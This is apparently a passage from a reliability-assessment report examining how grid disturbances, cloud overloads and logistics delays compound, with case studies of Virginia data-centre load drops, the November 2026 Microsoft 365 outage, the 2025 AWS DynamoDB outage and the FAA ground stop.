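Faults can also travel from data centres to the grid. When a power line short-circuits, the voltage dips across the surrounding area until breakers disconnect the line, usually within a fraction of a second. A data centre may respond by switching to its batteries and then its generators. This is sensible for one site, but if dozens do it at once, the grid suddenly has more generation than demand. Its frequency rises, and so does the voltage, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, it can damage equipment or cause other parts of the grid to disconnect.

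The first case to attract wide attention occurred in northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line led data centres to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, investigated and published *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. According to NS Energy's summary, *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*, there were six successive faults in 82 seconds. The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, from a normal 60, and the voltage to 7 percent above nominal.

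After a line trips, automatic equipment reconnects it in case the fault has cleared, as it often has after a lightning strike. If the fault is still there, each attempt causes another voltage dip. Many data centres' backup systems count these dips, and after several in quick succession they keep the data centre off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. NERC (2025) called this the "3 strikes you're out" approach. Both designs are reasonable, since one restores power lines quickly and the other protects servers from an unreliable supply. In this case, they combined to disconnect 60 data centres from the grid after a fault on one line.

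Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reported that the demand did not return for hours. Its headline goes further than NERC's findings. Operators had to lower the voltage, but NERC concluded that it had not risen enough to threaten the grid's reliability.

A larger event followed two years later in the same area. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., and the Virginia utility Dominion. At 7.56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled free from its sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently after badly tightened bolts had made it overheat. Breakers cleared the fault within two or three cycles of the alternating current, at most 50 milliseconds. The equipment tried several times to reconnect the line. Twenty-four seconds after the first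 fault, 2,970 megawatts of data-centre demand disappeared.

A second wave of load, totalling 1,099 megawatts, left the grid 67 seconds after the first. PJM attributed it to high voltage caused by the first wave, which would make the event a cascade. This is plausible because operators were receiving abnormal-voltage alarms and capacitors, which raise voltage, were disconnecting. But the last failed attempt to reconnect the line came only ten seconds before the second wave, so some of those sites may have been responding to another voltage dip instead. Recordings from the data centres would help determine the cause.

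PJM's demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, and the frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. PJM had never experienced a larger loss of this kind, but operators corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, and the rules allow 30. The data centres were back on the grid within half an hour. PJM belongs to the grid that covers most of eastern North America, and that grid's size limits how far the frequency can move. The same loss would have moved the frequency further in Texas, which has its own, smaller grid.

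If a data centre's generators start, the online shop or AI model it hosts keeps running and customers notice nothing. But all the affected sites then depend on their backups at the same time. If both of the distributor's AI providers ran their models in northern Virginia, one loose conductor could put both on generators, and a latent fault like the one in London could then interrupt service at either site.

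It is also unclear how much of this demand came from AI. Data centres in northern Virginia also do ordinary cloud computing, and PJM and Dominion did not separate the two. At a February conference held by NERC (2026), the Texas grid operator ERCOT presented a series of similar losses since 2023, most of them at cryptocurrency mines. The hazard comes from large quantities of sensitive power electronics, whatever the computers are used for.

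### Power swings from AI training

A hazard more specific to AI comes from training large models, which developers do on thousands of chips working in step. The chips alternate between calculating and pausing to exchange results. They draw less power during the pauses, so the whole cluster's demand can fall and rise every few seconds or faster. If a cluster that draws 300 megawatts falls to 150 during each pause, the grid must handle repeated swings as large as the demand of a small city.

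The timing of the swings can matter as much as their size. Generators in different parts of a grid naturally speed up and slow down slightly relative to each other, often in cycles of a few seconds. If a cluster's demand rises and falls at about the same rate, it can make these oscillations grow.

E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* reported that NERC considers the power fluctuations from AI training a "high impact" risk. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reported that the organisation had observed significant oscillations and sudden drops in demand that developed within seconds and left operators little or no time to respond, but it did not give the size, place or date of the oscillations. The case for acting on training swings therefore rests more on engineering reasoning than the case for acting on simultaneous disconnection, which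 rests on measured events.

### Rules and remedies

Grid planners were slow to see these problems partly because their models left them out. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a power station, but not for an equally large loss of demand. In a paper for its board, NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted the disconnections. It had also surveyed grid companies after an alert in September 2025. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reported that, for 77 percent of the roughly 33,000 megawatts of operating data-centre demand NERC evaluated, modelling tools could not predict what the sites would do in a disturbance.

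In May 2026, NERC issued a highest-level alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It set out seven "essential actions", including collecting the settings of data centres' backup systems, installing fault recorders and testing sites at voltages 10 percent above and below normal. Companies had to report their progress but face no penalty for ignoring the actions. In one action, NERC asks planners to ensure that routine line faults do not cut off data centres' supply, but this excludes reductions initiated by the data centres' own equipment, as happened in Virginia. For those, NERC asks only that grid companies work with data centres on improvements where possible.

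On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by 31 December. A plan for a second set is due by 1 March 2027, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. According to Wharton's presentation, the first set will not include the most relevant rule, a minimum ride-through requirement, which PJM expects in 2027.

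A ride-through requirement obliges a site to stay connected through a disturbance of a given depth and duration. For example, the site might have to tolerate a deep dip for a fraction of a second and a shallow one for much longer. PJM (2026) proposed such limits for voltage and frequency in September, along with rules on how a site's demand should recover after a fault, because thousands of megawatts returning at once would cause another disturbance. PJM took a similar step in 2019, when it adopted voluntary guidelines for wind and solar farms, which also used to disconnect during minor disturbances.

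The rules will take time to reach sites that already exist. Under PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), sites already operating or under way would have until at least 1 November 2027 to comply, though PJM could require a site that was making the grid unstable to comply sooner. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November. Texas is further ahead. The first sites built to its new standard were about to open that month, according to Cooper (2026) in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*. Cooper argued that predictable rules need not slow construction, but he runs ON.energy, a vendor in this market.

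Size thresholds may leave some sites uncovered. In May, NERC's draft criteria would have covered sites of 20 megawatts or more, but by August the threshold was 50 megawatts. The 60 data centres that disconnected in July 2024 dropped an average of 25 megawatts each, which shows that many medium-sized sites can add up to a serious event. The average doesn't show how many would fall below the threshold, because some may have belonged to larger campuses that would count as one site.

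Ride-through also shifts some of the risk back to the data centre. Servers and cooling equipment can tolerate only limited electrical disturbance, and the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told SAN that NERC's guidance should reflect those limits. The Dutch outage supports this point, since a three-millisecond drop disabled a chiller controller. A site whose servers meet a ride-through requirement could still overheat an hour later if its pumps lack protection.

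Batteries can reduce this conflict. During a dip they can supply the servers while the site stays connected, then return the load to the grid gradually. They can also smooth training swings by charging during the pauses and discharging when the chips are busy. Most large data centres already have batteries, but in Virginia the batteries' control settings took the sites off the grid and kept them off. Changing the settings may therefore achieve as much as new equipment at some sites, although older backup systems may not allow it. Frequent charging and discharging also wears batteries out, and a battery sized for smoothing may have too little energy left when the power fails.

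Software offers a cheaper way to deal with swings in power demand during training. A developer can give the chips unnecessary calculations during pauses, which steadies demand but wastes electricity, or limit how quickly their power draw changes, which may slow the training. *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026), an interview with two energy specialists from Carbon Direct, also discusses how software and batteries might eventually let data centres help stabilise the grid. Many sites would then have to coordinate their responses to the grid. If they all ran the same control program, a bug could make them all respond wrongly at the same time.

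## Following an overload through cloud software

During the London outage, failover overloaded the neighbouring zones by sending them the lost zone's work. An overload like that can continue after engineers have repaired the original fault, because failover, repeated requests and health checks can all add work to servers that are already too busy.

### From lost servers to repeated requests

Suppose an AI provider runs a service on ten servers. Each can process 100 requests a second, and a total of 850 arrive each second, so every server runs at 85 percent of capacity. Two servers then fail. The load balancer, the software that distributes requests among the servers, sends all 850 to the remaining eight. Each now receives about 106 requests a second, which is more than it can process.

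More generally, if *k* of *n* servers fail, the load on each remaining server is multiplied by *n*/(*n* − *k*). At 85 percent, the provider can lose one of its ten servers, which raises the load on the other nine to 94 percent, but it can't lose two. To survive losing two, it would have to run all ten at 80 percent or less.

If an overloaded server crashes, its load shifts to the others, and they soon crash too. The load would be 121 percent of capacity with seven servers left and 142 percent with six. If the servers slow down instead of crashing, a queue forms. Every second, 50 more requests arrive than the eight servers can process, so after a minute 3,000 are waiting and a new one takes almost four seconds to reach the front.

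Now suppose customers' software gives up after three seconds and tries again, making up to three attempts. The abandoned requests usually stay in the queue, so the servers spend time on answers nobody is waiting for. This is especially wasteful with AI models, because one long answer can occupy expensive chips for many seconds. Once every attempt is timing out, 850 new requests a second produce 2,550 attempts a second.

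Engineers then repair the two failed servers, and capacity returns to 1,000 requests a second. That is enough for the 850 a second that the ten servers handled before the fault, but far too little for the current 2,550. If customers keep making three attempts each, new requests have to fall below about 333 a second before the servers can catch up.

### Metastable failure

Bronson, Charapko and colleagues (2021) named this kind of overload a "metastable failure" in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. Such a failure sustains itself after its trigger has gone. Throughput stays low, whereas in an ordinary overload it recovers once the shock is over, as Haeberlen (2025) points out in *Modeling Metastability*. In the example, the loss of two servers triggered the failure, and repeated requests kept it going.

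Drawing on a decade of running very large systems, Bronson and colleagues found that a brief surge in demand can be enough to cause such failures, without any software bug, configuration error or hardware failure. They also found that the root cause is often a feature that makes the system more efficient or reliable. For example, retrying is the right response to a single lost request but is harmful when every request is late.

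An assessor can easily miss the danger because the service works normally until the trigger occurs. Ten servers at 85 percent look the same on a monitoring screen whether customers make one attempt or three. The difference appears only when engineers repair the original fault and the service stays down.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports from organisations of all sizes and studied 22 metastable failures in depth. They showed that these failures also happen outside Facebook, the source of the earlier paper's examples. The study doesn't show how often they happen, because many companies publish no reports. Brooker (2021) praised the earlier paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since specialists in control systems and operations research already knew these problems well.

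### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email and calendar service for organisations, failed around the world for almost 24 hours. Customers connect to it through a network gateway, a large group of servers that accept connections and pass them on. Microsoft has two gateway systems of different designs, and most of its services can move between them, but Exchange Online could not.

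Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the incident to a latent defect in the gateway servers and three operating conditions that would normally have been harmless, even together. Times in this account are UTC.

| Condition | When it began | Why it seemed safe |
|---|---|---|
| A defect in the gateway software | July | It had caused no visible trouble for more than three months |
| Nearly 14 percent of gateway capacity offline | Before the outage | The other servers had room to spare |
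| Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service, moved to Exchange Online's gateway | 1.07 a.m. on 12 November | It was a routine failover after a routing problem |
| Peak demand in North America | The afternoon of 12 November | It happens every working day |

Months of daily peaks had not exposed the defect, so a normal peak was evidently not enough to do so. With 14 percent of the servers missing, each of the others had to carry about 16 percent more load, even before the Teams traffic arrived. Microsoft said the missing capacity alone would not have caused the outage.

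The defect was lock contention. A software lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. A server with more processor cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them can be left waiting for the same lock. Connections then pile up until the server runs out of processing power and memory. In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explained that the company's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores and had used different traffic. The newest servers were therefore the most vulnerable and the least tested. Microsoft had released the change gradually over several weeks, but a gradual release could not expose a defect that appeared only under unusually heavy load.

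There was some warning before the outage, which Microsoft says began at 4.20 p.m. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, isolated servers began to fail in some regions after the Teams traffic moved. As each server stopped responding, the traffic management system sent that server's connections to the others, which made them more likely to fail in the same way.

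Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) tracked the collapse using data from broadband providers. Traffic to Exchange Online dropped in Santiago and Chicago at about 5.33 p.m. Most of the United States and Canada followed within eight minutes, and London, Brazil and India by 5.52 p.m. Microsoft's engineers therefore had a little over an hour between the first serious trouble and the worldwide collapse. They did not establish until 7.20 p.m. that the extra load on each server came from missing servers, not from a rise in total traffic.

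Microsoft first said that more than 80 percent of servers were unresponsive. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, the final report applies that figure to North America and attributes the missing capacity to servers that were out of service while Microsoft installed a new software version. Lamanna had blamed an unrelated issue from the previous day.

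Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of capacity units, partly to keep trouble in one region from spreading to others. These partitions failed to contain the outage, which Lamanna attributed to "a separate issue" that he did not describe. According to the final report, when North American capacity ran out, the system shifted traffic to other regions to keep customers connected, which spread the overload to those regions. It isn't clear whether this was the issue Lamanna meant.

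### Why restarting the servers failed

Engineers restarted many servers, but waiting connections overwhelmed them almost at once. Infoblox found that connection attempts rose as much as 68 percent above the expected level, as Outlook and people's phones kept retrying, while responses fell about 73 percent below it. The restarted servers still had the July defect and could face more traffic than before.

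The usual tools for reversing a change were little help because this one was months old, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code. They then removed each server from service, restarted it, installed the update, restarted it again and returned it to service, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). They worked on large groups of servers, sometimes more than half a region at a time, and let traffic back gradually. Working in large groups made sense because a few servers returning alone would have had to handle the whole backlog.

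Infoblox calls this a metastable failure. The label partly fits, because most locations stayed down until about 11.20 the next morning, even though North America's afternoon peak had passed and connection attempts had eased overnight. But the defect also remained, so the waiting traffic was not the only thing keeping the servers down. Removing the defect and leaving the waiting traffic alone would have been a clearer test, but it would have been irresponsible to try it.

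Confusion among the engineers may also have slowed them down. According to IBTimes UK, they exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats, and a Microsoft executive wrote afterwards that diagnostic data had been scattered across several systems.

IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reported that the outage affected hundreds of NHS hospitals, GP practices and community services in Britain, and that some operations were cancelled. The outage also disrupted AI tools that relied on Microsoft's services. In IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, Anthropic said that the tools Claude uses to search customers' Microsoft mail and calendars had returned errors for many requests. OpenAI recorded errors in its own Microsoft 365 connector. If clinics emailed their orders to the medical-supply distributor, the outage could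 have left it with no new orders to plan, even if both of its AI providers were working perfectly.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), an outage a year earlier had lasted more than 14 hours, although engineers repaired the original fault in less than three hours.

The original fault was a race condition, a defect that appears only when processes act in a certain order. It affected the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. One program writes plans listing the addresses to use, and three copies of a second program, each in a different availability zone, apply them. Late on 19 October, Pacific time, two of those copies interfered with each other.

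1. The first copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The second copy put a much newer plan into effect and began to delete old ones.
3. The first copy, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second copy's clean-up deleted that old plan, which left DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia with no servers behind it.

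The deletion also left records that prevented all three copies from repairing the damage, so people had to repair it. Running three copies in three zones was a sensible defence against losing a zone, but this fault could occur only with more than one copy running.

Engineers had restored the addresses by 2.25 a.m. The troubles that followed had different causes and needed different remedies.

| Time (Pacific) | Problem | What engineers did |
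|---|---|---|
| 11.48 p.m. to 2.25 a.m. | Software could not find DynamoDB | Restored the addresses by hand |
| 2.25 to 5.28 a.m. | The system that manages physical servers could not regain control of them | Limited new work and restarted parts of the system |
| 5.28 to 10.36 a.m. | New virtual machines waited for their network settings | Reduced the load and worked through the backlog |
| 5.30 a.m. to 2.09 p.m. | Some load balancers lost working capacity | Turned off automatic failover at 9.36 a.m. |

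The event in the second row is the closest to a metastable failure. AWS's management system holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary claim that it must keep renewing. Many leases had expired during the database outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The system therefore made no progress even though the database was working again. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers took until 4.14 a.m. to find an approach that worked.

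The load balancers were caught in a different loop. Health checks failed on new machines whose network settings had not arrived yet, so the system removed healthy machines and then restored them when the next check passed. The constant changes overloaded the health-checking system, which triggered automatic failover and removed still more capacity. Engineers solved the problem by switching off automatic failover, a safety feature.

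Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. A customer with a spare machine running could therefore have been better off than one that planned to start a new machine when needed. The distributor should ask its AI providers which plan they rely on.

In both companies' outages, the original defect was latent and automatic recovery made matters worse, but different problems prolonged them. Microsoft had to find and remove its defect before the gateway could recover. AWS repaired its database fairly quickly, then spent most of the outage clearing backlogs that had grown in the meantime. Better testing of the address software might have prevented the AWS outage, but rehearsing a mass restart could have shortened it whatever the cause.

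### Faster patching as a source of faults

The Microsoft outage was the first of several that month. On 13 November the US aviation regulator, the FAA, stopped flights across the country, and over the next four days JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had outages. US officials ruled out a coordinated attack. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, thought organisations were causing the outages by patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before. AI models have found thousands of software flaws in recent months, which leaves administrators with more patches to install and less time to prepare each one.

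Microsoft said its own outage was "not related to cyber or AI", and later specifically ruled out AI tools as the cause. Clayton's general point could still hold, since AI could increase the number of patches without having written or installed the faulty one. But the published details give little reason to apply his explanation to Microsoft. The July change fixed an earlier problem in the gateway, and Microsoft has not described it as a security patch or linked it to a flaw that AI found. The change also wasn't obviously rushed, since the rollout took weeks.

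The evidence on the other outages is thin. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* reported that the FAA's trouble began when workers replaced copper wire with fibre-optic cable, which flooded an older system with data. That was an upgrade but not a software patch. Chase cited a software bug, Apple an internal update, and the NSA routine maintenance. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, was fairly confident that the push to fix vulnerabilities was mainly responsible. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, thought nobody had fully explained the outages.

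Others suspected a closer connection. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), T.J. Marlin, the head of Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suggested that the outages shared a supplier, update or dependency. That argument depends on how many large outages occur in an ordinary week, and Marlin did not give a figure. Journalists were also looking for more outages after the first two.

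Secretary of State Marco Rubio insisted that the incidents were unrelated, according to Rediff's *Microsoft, FAA, bank outages unrelated, no hostile actor involved* (2026). He could be right about the technical causes even if Clayton is right about patching. If a hundred companies rush to install different patches in the same week, their failures may be more likely to coincide even without a technical link. In that case, an assessor who multiplied the two AI providers' average outage rates would underestimate the chance of losing both at once.

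A patch can add to a compound failure by introducing a latent fault or by taking servers out of service while it is installed. Microsoft's outage involved both a faulty change and capacity lost to a software deployment, though neither was necessarily a patch. Postponing patches is also risky, because known flaws stay unfixed. Microsoft now wants to get urgent security fixes from detection to safe worldwide deployment within an hour. A recent urgent fix took five or six days. With only an hour, engineers would have very little time to watch the first patched servers for trouble and could not see how they behave at the next day's peak.

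### Limiting an overload

Load shedding means refusing some requests so the servers can finish the others. In the ten-server example, the eight remaining servers could refuse 50 requests a second and answer the other 800, so about 94 percent of customers would get a prompt reply. Without shedding, nearly every request might time out. Microsoft has made load shedding part of its repair programme, and AWS used a form of it when it limited new work during its recovery.

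Refusing a request also takes some processing, so a system must shed load before requests reach the overloaded part. Microsoft's defect was in the software that handles incoming connections. A server that had to accept a connection before refusing it would probably have run into the same lock. Shedding can also drop the wrong requests. During its outage, AWS held back background work to protect requests that needed an immediate answer. If the distributor sent its daily plan as a cheap background job, a provider with the same policy might delay it behind thousands of casual questions. The distributor should find out how its provider ranks its requests.

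A provider can reduce the extra load from retries by asking customers' software to wait longer after each failure, with some random variation so that they don't all retry at once. It can also cap retries at a percentage of new requests. With a 10 percent cap, the 850 requests in the example become at most 935. Eight servers would still be overloaded, at 117 percent of capacity, but the service could begin to recover as soon as the other two returned.

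Retry limits work poorly when each layer sets its own. If a phone app, a company's server and a provider's gateway each make three attempts, one request can become 27. The provider may not control the software that is retrying, and it doesn't control people who keep pressing a button. Limits can also be too strict. During the November outage, Microsoft had Exchange Online keep trying to deliver messages for 48 hours instead of 24, because giving up would have meant losing mail. The distributor's software should likewise keep trying, at longer intervals, until the planning window closes.

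Isolation divides servers into groups so that an overload in one cannot reach the rest, but the groups then can't share spare capacity. Suppose the provider splits its ten servers into two groups of five, each with half the customers. If one group loses a server, the load on its other four rises to 106 percent of capacity, whereas in a shared pool of ten it would have risen to a manageable 94 percent. If one group loses two, the load on its last three rises to 142 percent and they will probably fail, but the other group's customers are unaffected. Isolation therefore makes a partial outage more likely and a total one less likely. The distributor might accept that if its two providers were independent, but a hospital with one provider might not.

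Failover between groups can undo the isolation, as it did when Microsoft's traffic left North America. After the outage, Microsoft planned to make its failure zones smaller, partition the gateway's capacity and change how Teams fails over, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). A strict limit on traffic between groups would help contain the next overload, but during an ordinary local fault it would leave some customers without service while servers elsewhere had spare capacity.

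Separate server groups can also depend on the same underlying service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event* (2024) describes how trouble in one internal cell, AWS's word for an isolated group, disrupted logging, data storage and several other services for almost seven hours. Isolating the cell did little to protect these services because they all depended on it. After an earlier outage, AWS (2021) said that a single internal network hosted its monitoring, internal address system, authorisation services and part of the software that controls virtual machines. When a provider describes its server groups as isolated, the assessor should ask which of these services the groups share, and whether engineers could still see what was happening if a shared service stopped.

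## Following a shortage or delay in logistics

Late parts, fuel or engineers make an outage last longer, which gives a second fault more time to occur before the first is repaired. Digital faults can also stop goods and people from moving. On 13 November 2026, the day after Microsoft's email service collapsed, a fault in a communications network stopped aircraft from taking off across the United States.

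### The ground stop of 13 November

The ground stop was not an AI failure. The head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to Hindustan Times' *L3Harris, contractor that revamped Trump’s Qatar-gifted jet, questioned by Sean Duffy*. The FAA had recently begun introducing an AI-enhanced traffic tool called SMART, but its maker denied any connection to the ground stop, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026). The case is relevant because an AI service that plans transport depends on similar networks.

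Bedford gave Congress a preliminary account on 1 December, which FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes at length. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, was replacing copper lines with fibre. On 21 October, one of its technicians tried and failed to install a new router at El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, unaware that a fault in the primary fibre line was preventing the router from configuring itself properly. A flood of messages then spread over a backup copper line into the rest of the network.

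The trouble began at about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, older equipment became unstable when the network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That is only 200 to 250 a second, so the equipment evidently had little capacity to handle unusual traffic. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and at several facilities that guide aircraft near airports. Some frequencies and radar feeds kept working, but the FAA stopped departures because controllers could not depend on them. The roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air all landed safely.

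Flights resumed at 8.15 p.m., after L3Harris had blocked the El Dorado site and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. The FAA had also switched off a broadcasting function on the routers that started the flood and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones.

### Why the backups did not contain the fault

The backup line at El Dorado, which would have protected against a break in the main line, was working and carried the flood. Controllers at times had trouble with both primary and backup lines, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. This was presumably because both relied on routers that the flood had overwhelmed, in which case more lines into the same routers would not have helped.

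Blocking two sites eventually helped to stabilise the network, and an automatic limit on the messages that any one site could send might have done something similar within seconds. If engineers set the limit too low, though, it could cut off a site during a real emergency, when traffic is unusually heavy.

Finding the source took hours. *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, describes a post-mortem in which Cisco concluded that L3Harris had prolonged the disruption by detecting the instability late. Cisco made the older routers, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and L3Harris said its operations centre was fully staffed.

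The FAA had faced a similar problem in 2009, when a replacement router with a configuration error blocked three-quarters of the routes over two of its networks. Staff noticed trouble eight minutes after the work began, according to eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure*. But they struggled to find the cause, partly because alarms for overloaded processors did not alert anyone and other maintenance was under way in Virginia.

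The timing of the work in Arkansas made the consequences worse. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that his department had expected a remote site to have little or no effect on the national airspace, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. That was why the work took place on a busy Friday afternoon, whereas the FAA usually schedules maintenance at its major facilities for the night. An assessor should therefore ask what a site can send to the rest of the network as well as what it does, because a small radio station that serves few aircraft may still be able to overload the equipment that serves thousands.

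The organisations involved disagree about the cause.

| Source | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Bedford, FAA | A bad installation on a faulty fibre line exposed a "dormant vulnerability" in the network's design |
| Duffy, Transportation Department | L3Harris configured and placed a sound router wrongly |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse |
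| Cisco, maker of the older routers | L3Harris used a broadcasting feature at the edge of the network that is better suited to the centre |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, maker of the new router | The router worked as the installer had configured it |

Most of these explanations are compatible. A faulty line, a forced installation and a badly placed feature could all have been necessary for the failure, which would make it a compound failure, but nobody has shown that each was. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that on 2 December Duffy asked the department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's work and audit the FAA's oversight of it.

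Officials said that L3Harris had installed the same kind of router at least 68 times without trouble. Those installations are reassuring only if some of them involved a similarly faulty line. L3Harris had told lawmakers that 69 upgraded routers were in operation, a small share of the more than 3,600 the FAA expects to convert.

### Disruption after the repair

Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights on 13 November, including 9,082 by major airlines. The FAA said the ground stop did not cause all of them, and there had already been nearly 7,000 delays the day before. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* gives a figure of more than 18,000 cancellations over three days, affecting over 1.5 million passengers.

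Airlines were still disrupted on Friday evening, after the network had recovered. Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained* reported at least 827 diversions, including 670 flights that returned to their departure airports. Aircraft and crews were then in the wrong places for their next flights. On Sunday, airlines still cancelled or delayed more than 11,500 flights, although some of those delays would have happened anyway.

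The medical-supply distributor would have the same difficulty after a day without a delivery plan. Suppose its vans normally leave 90 percent full. A missed day creates a backlog equal to 90 percent of a day's capacity, and the vans have only 10 percent free each day, so the backlog takes nine delivery days to clear. In this simple model, losing the planning software for one afternoon might leave the clinics short of stock for more than a week. A second missed day during that time would do more harm than the first. Hiring extra vans would help, unless all the other local companies were also trying to hire them.

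### Repair time and the second fault

When a main part fails and its spare takes over, the system has no backup until engineers repair the main part. If the spare fails at random once in *m* days on average, the probability that it fails during a repair lasting *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*), where e is about 2.718. For repairs much shorter than *m* days, this is approximately *t*/*m*.

The table applies this formula to a spare that fails once in 1,000 days on average. The repair times are assumptions, and the probabilities are modelled.

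| Repair time | Why it might take this long | Chance that the spare fails first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | A local depot has the part | 0.2% |
| 14 days | The part comes from abroad | 1.4% |
| 60 days | The manufacturer has a backlog | 5.8% |
| 1 year | The manufacturer builds the part to order | 31% |
| 2 years | The same, with a long queue | 52% |

The spare is the same in the first and last rows. A purchasing department that chooses 60-day delivery over two-day delivery to save money multiplies the risk by about 29.

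The formula assumes that the spare pump fails independently of the first and at a constant rate. Both assumptions may be too favourable. A spare that normally shares the work may wear faster when it runs alone. If its failure rate doubles, the chance of losing it during a 60-day repair rises from 5.8 to 11 percent. Whatever broke the first pump, such as dirty water, may also be damaging the second.

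The spare may also have failed already. In September 2026, a circuit failed at a regional air traffic facility on the US East Coast. The only backup was a fibre line, and Demirjian reported in *Ground stop highlights chronic vulnerabilities in US air traffic system* that staff discovered a construction crew in New Jersey had severed 600 feet of it. Airlines cancelled more than 430 flights before the FAA restored service several hours later.

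An assessor should therefore count the time before anyone notices a fault as well as the time needed to repair it. Suppose a spare runs for an average of 1,000 days before a random fault, and staff test it every 30 days. A fault goes unnoticed for 15 days on average. If the repair takes two days, the spare is unavailable for 17 days in every 1,017, or 1.7 percent of the time. Weekly tests would reduce this to 0.5 percent. But if the repair takes 60 days, weekly tests reduce the figure only from 7 to 6 percent, and it would be better to keep a replacement part on site.

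Bedford told Congress that the FAA's network breaks somewhere every day, and that redundancy often prevents any effect on flights. If so, some part of the country is often relying on a backup. For passengers, how long each fault leaves a facility with a single working line matters more than the number of daily faults.

### Parts, buildings and people

The repair time in these calculations runs from the fault to the return to service, so it includes diagnosis, delivery, access to the site, installation and testing. Old equipment can be hard to repair even when the fault is simple. Bedford said FAA workers sometimes 3D-print replacement parts for obsolete machines, according to WUWM's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

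New equipment can also be slow to arrive. Manufacturers build many large transformers, and some generators, to order. Industry averages are a poor guide to a particular customer's wait, because some buyers may have reserved a place in the queue. The assessor should ask for a written delivery date for the exact model, and ask again regularly. For AI chips, the assessor should also ask whether a newer model would fit the existing servers, cooling and software. If not, the chip could take months to bring into use even if it arrives within a week.

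Running out of a cheap part can delay work as much as running out of an expensive one. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and China then blocked exports of chips that the company finished in China. Many of these chips were basic components that cost a few cents, but carmakers needed them, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. Before fitting a substitute, carmakers had to check that it would work safely in the car. Similar components go into the power supplies of servers and the controllers of cooling pumps, but they would probably be at the bottom of a list of critical spares ranked by price.

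Physical damage may require several kinds of repair. In March 2026, drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, affecting buildings, power and equipment. After such damage, engineers may have to make a building safe before electricians can enter, and restore power before anyone can test the servers. If those jobs took 60, 30 and 20 days, the site would be out of use for 110 days, and the modelled chance that a spare that fails once in 1,000 days would be lost during the outage would be 10 percent. Doing all three jobs at the same time, if that were possible, would cut the outage to 60 days.

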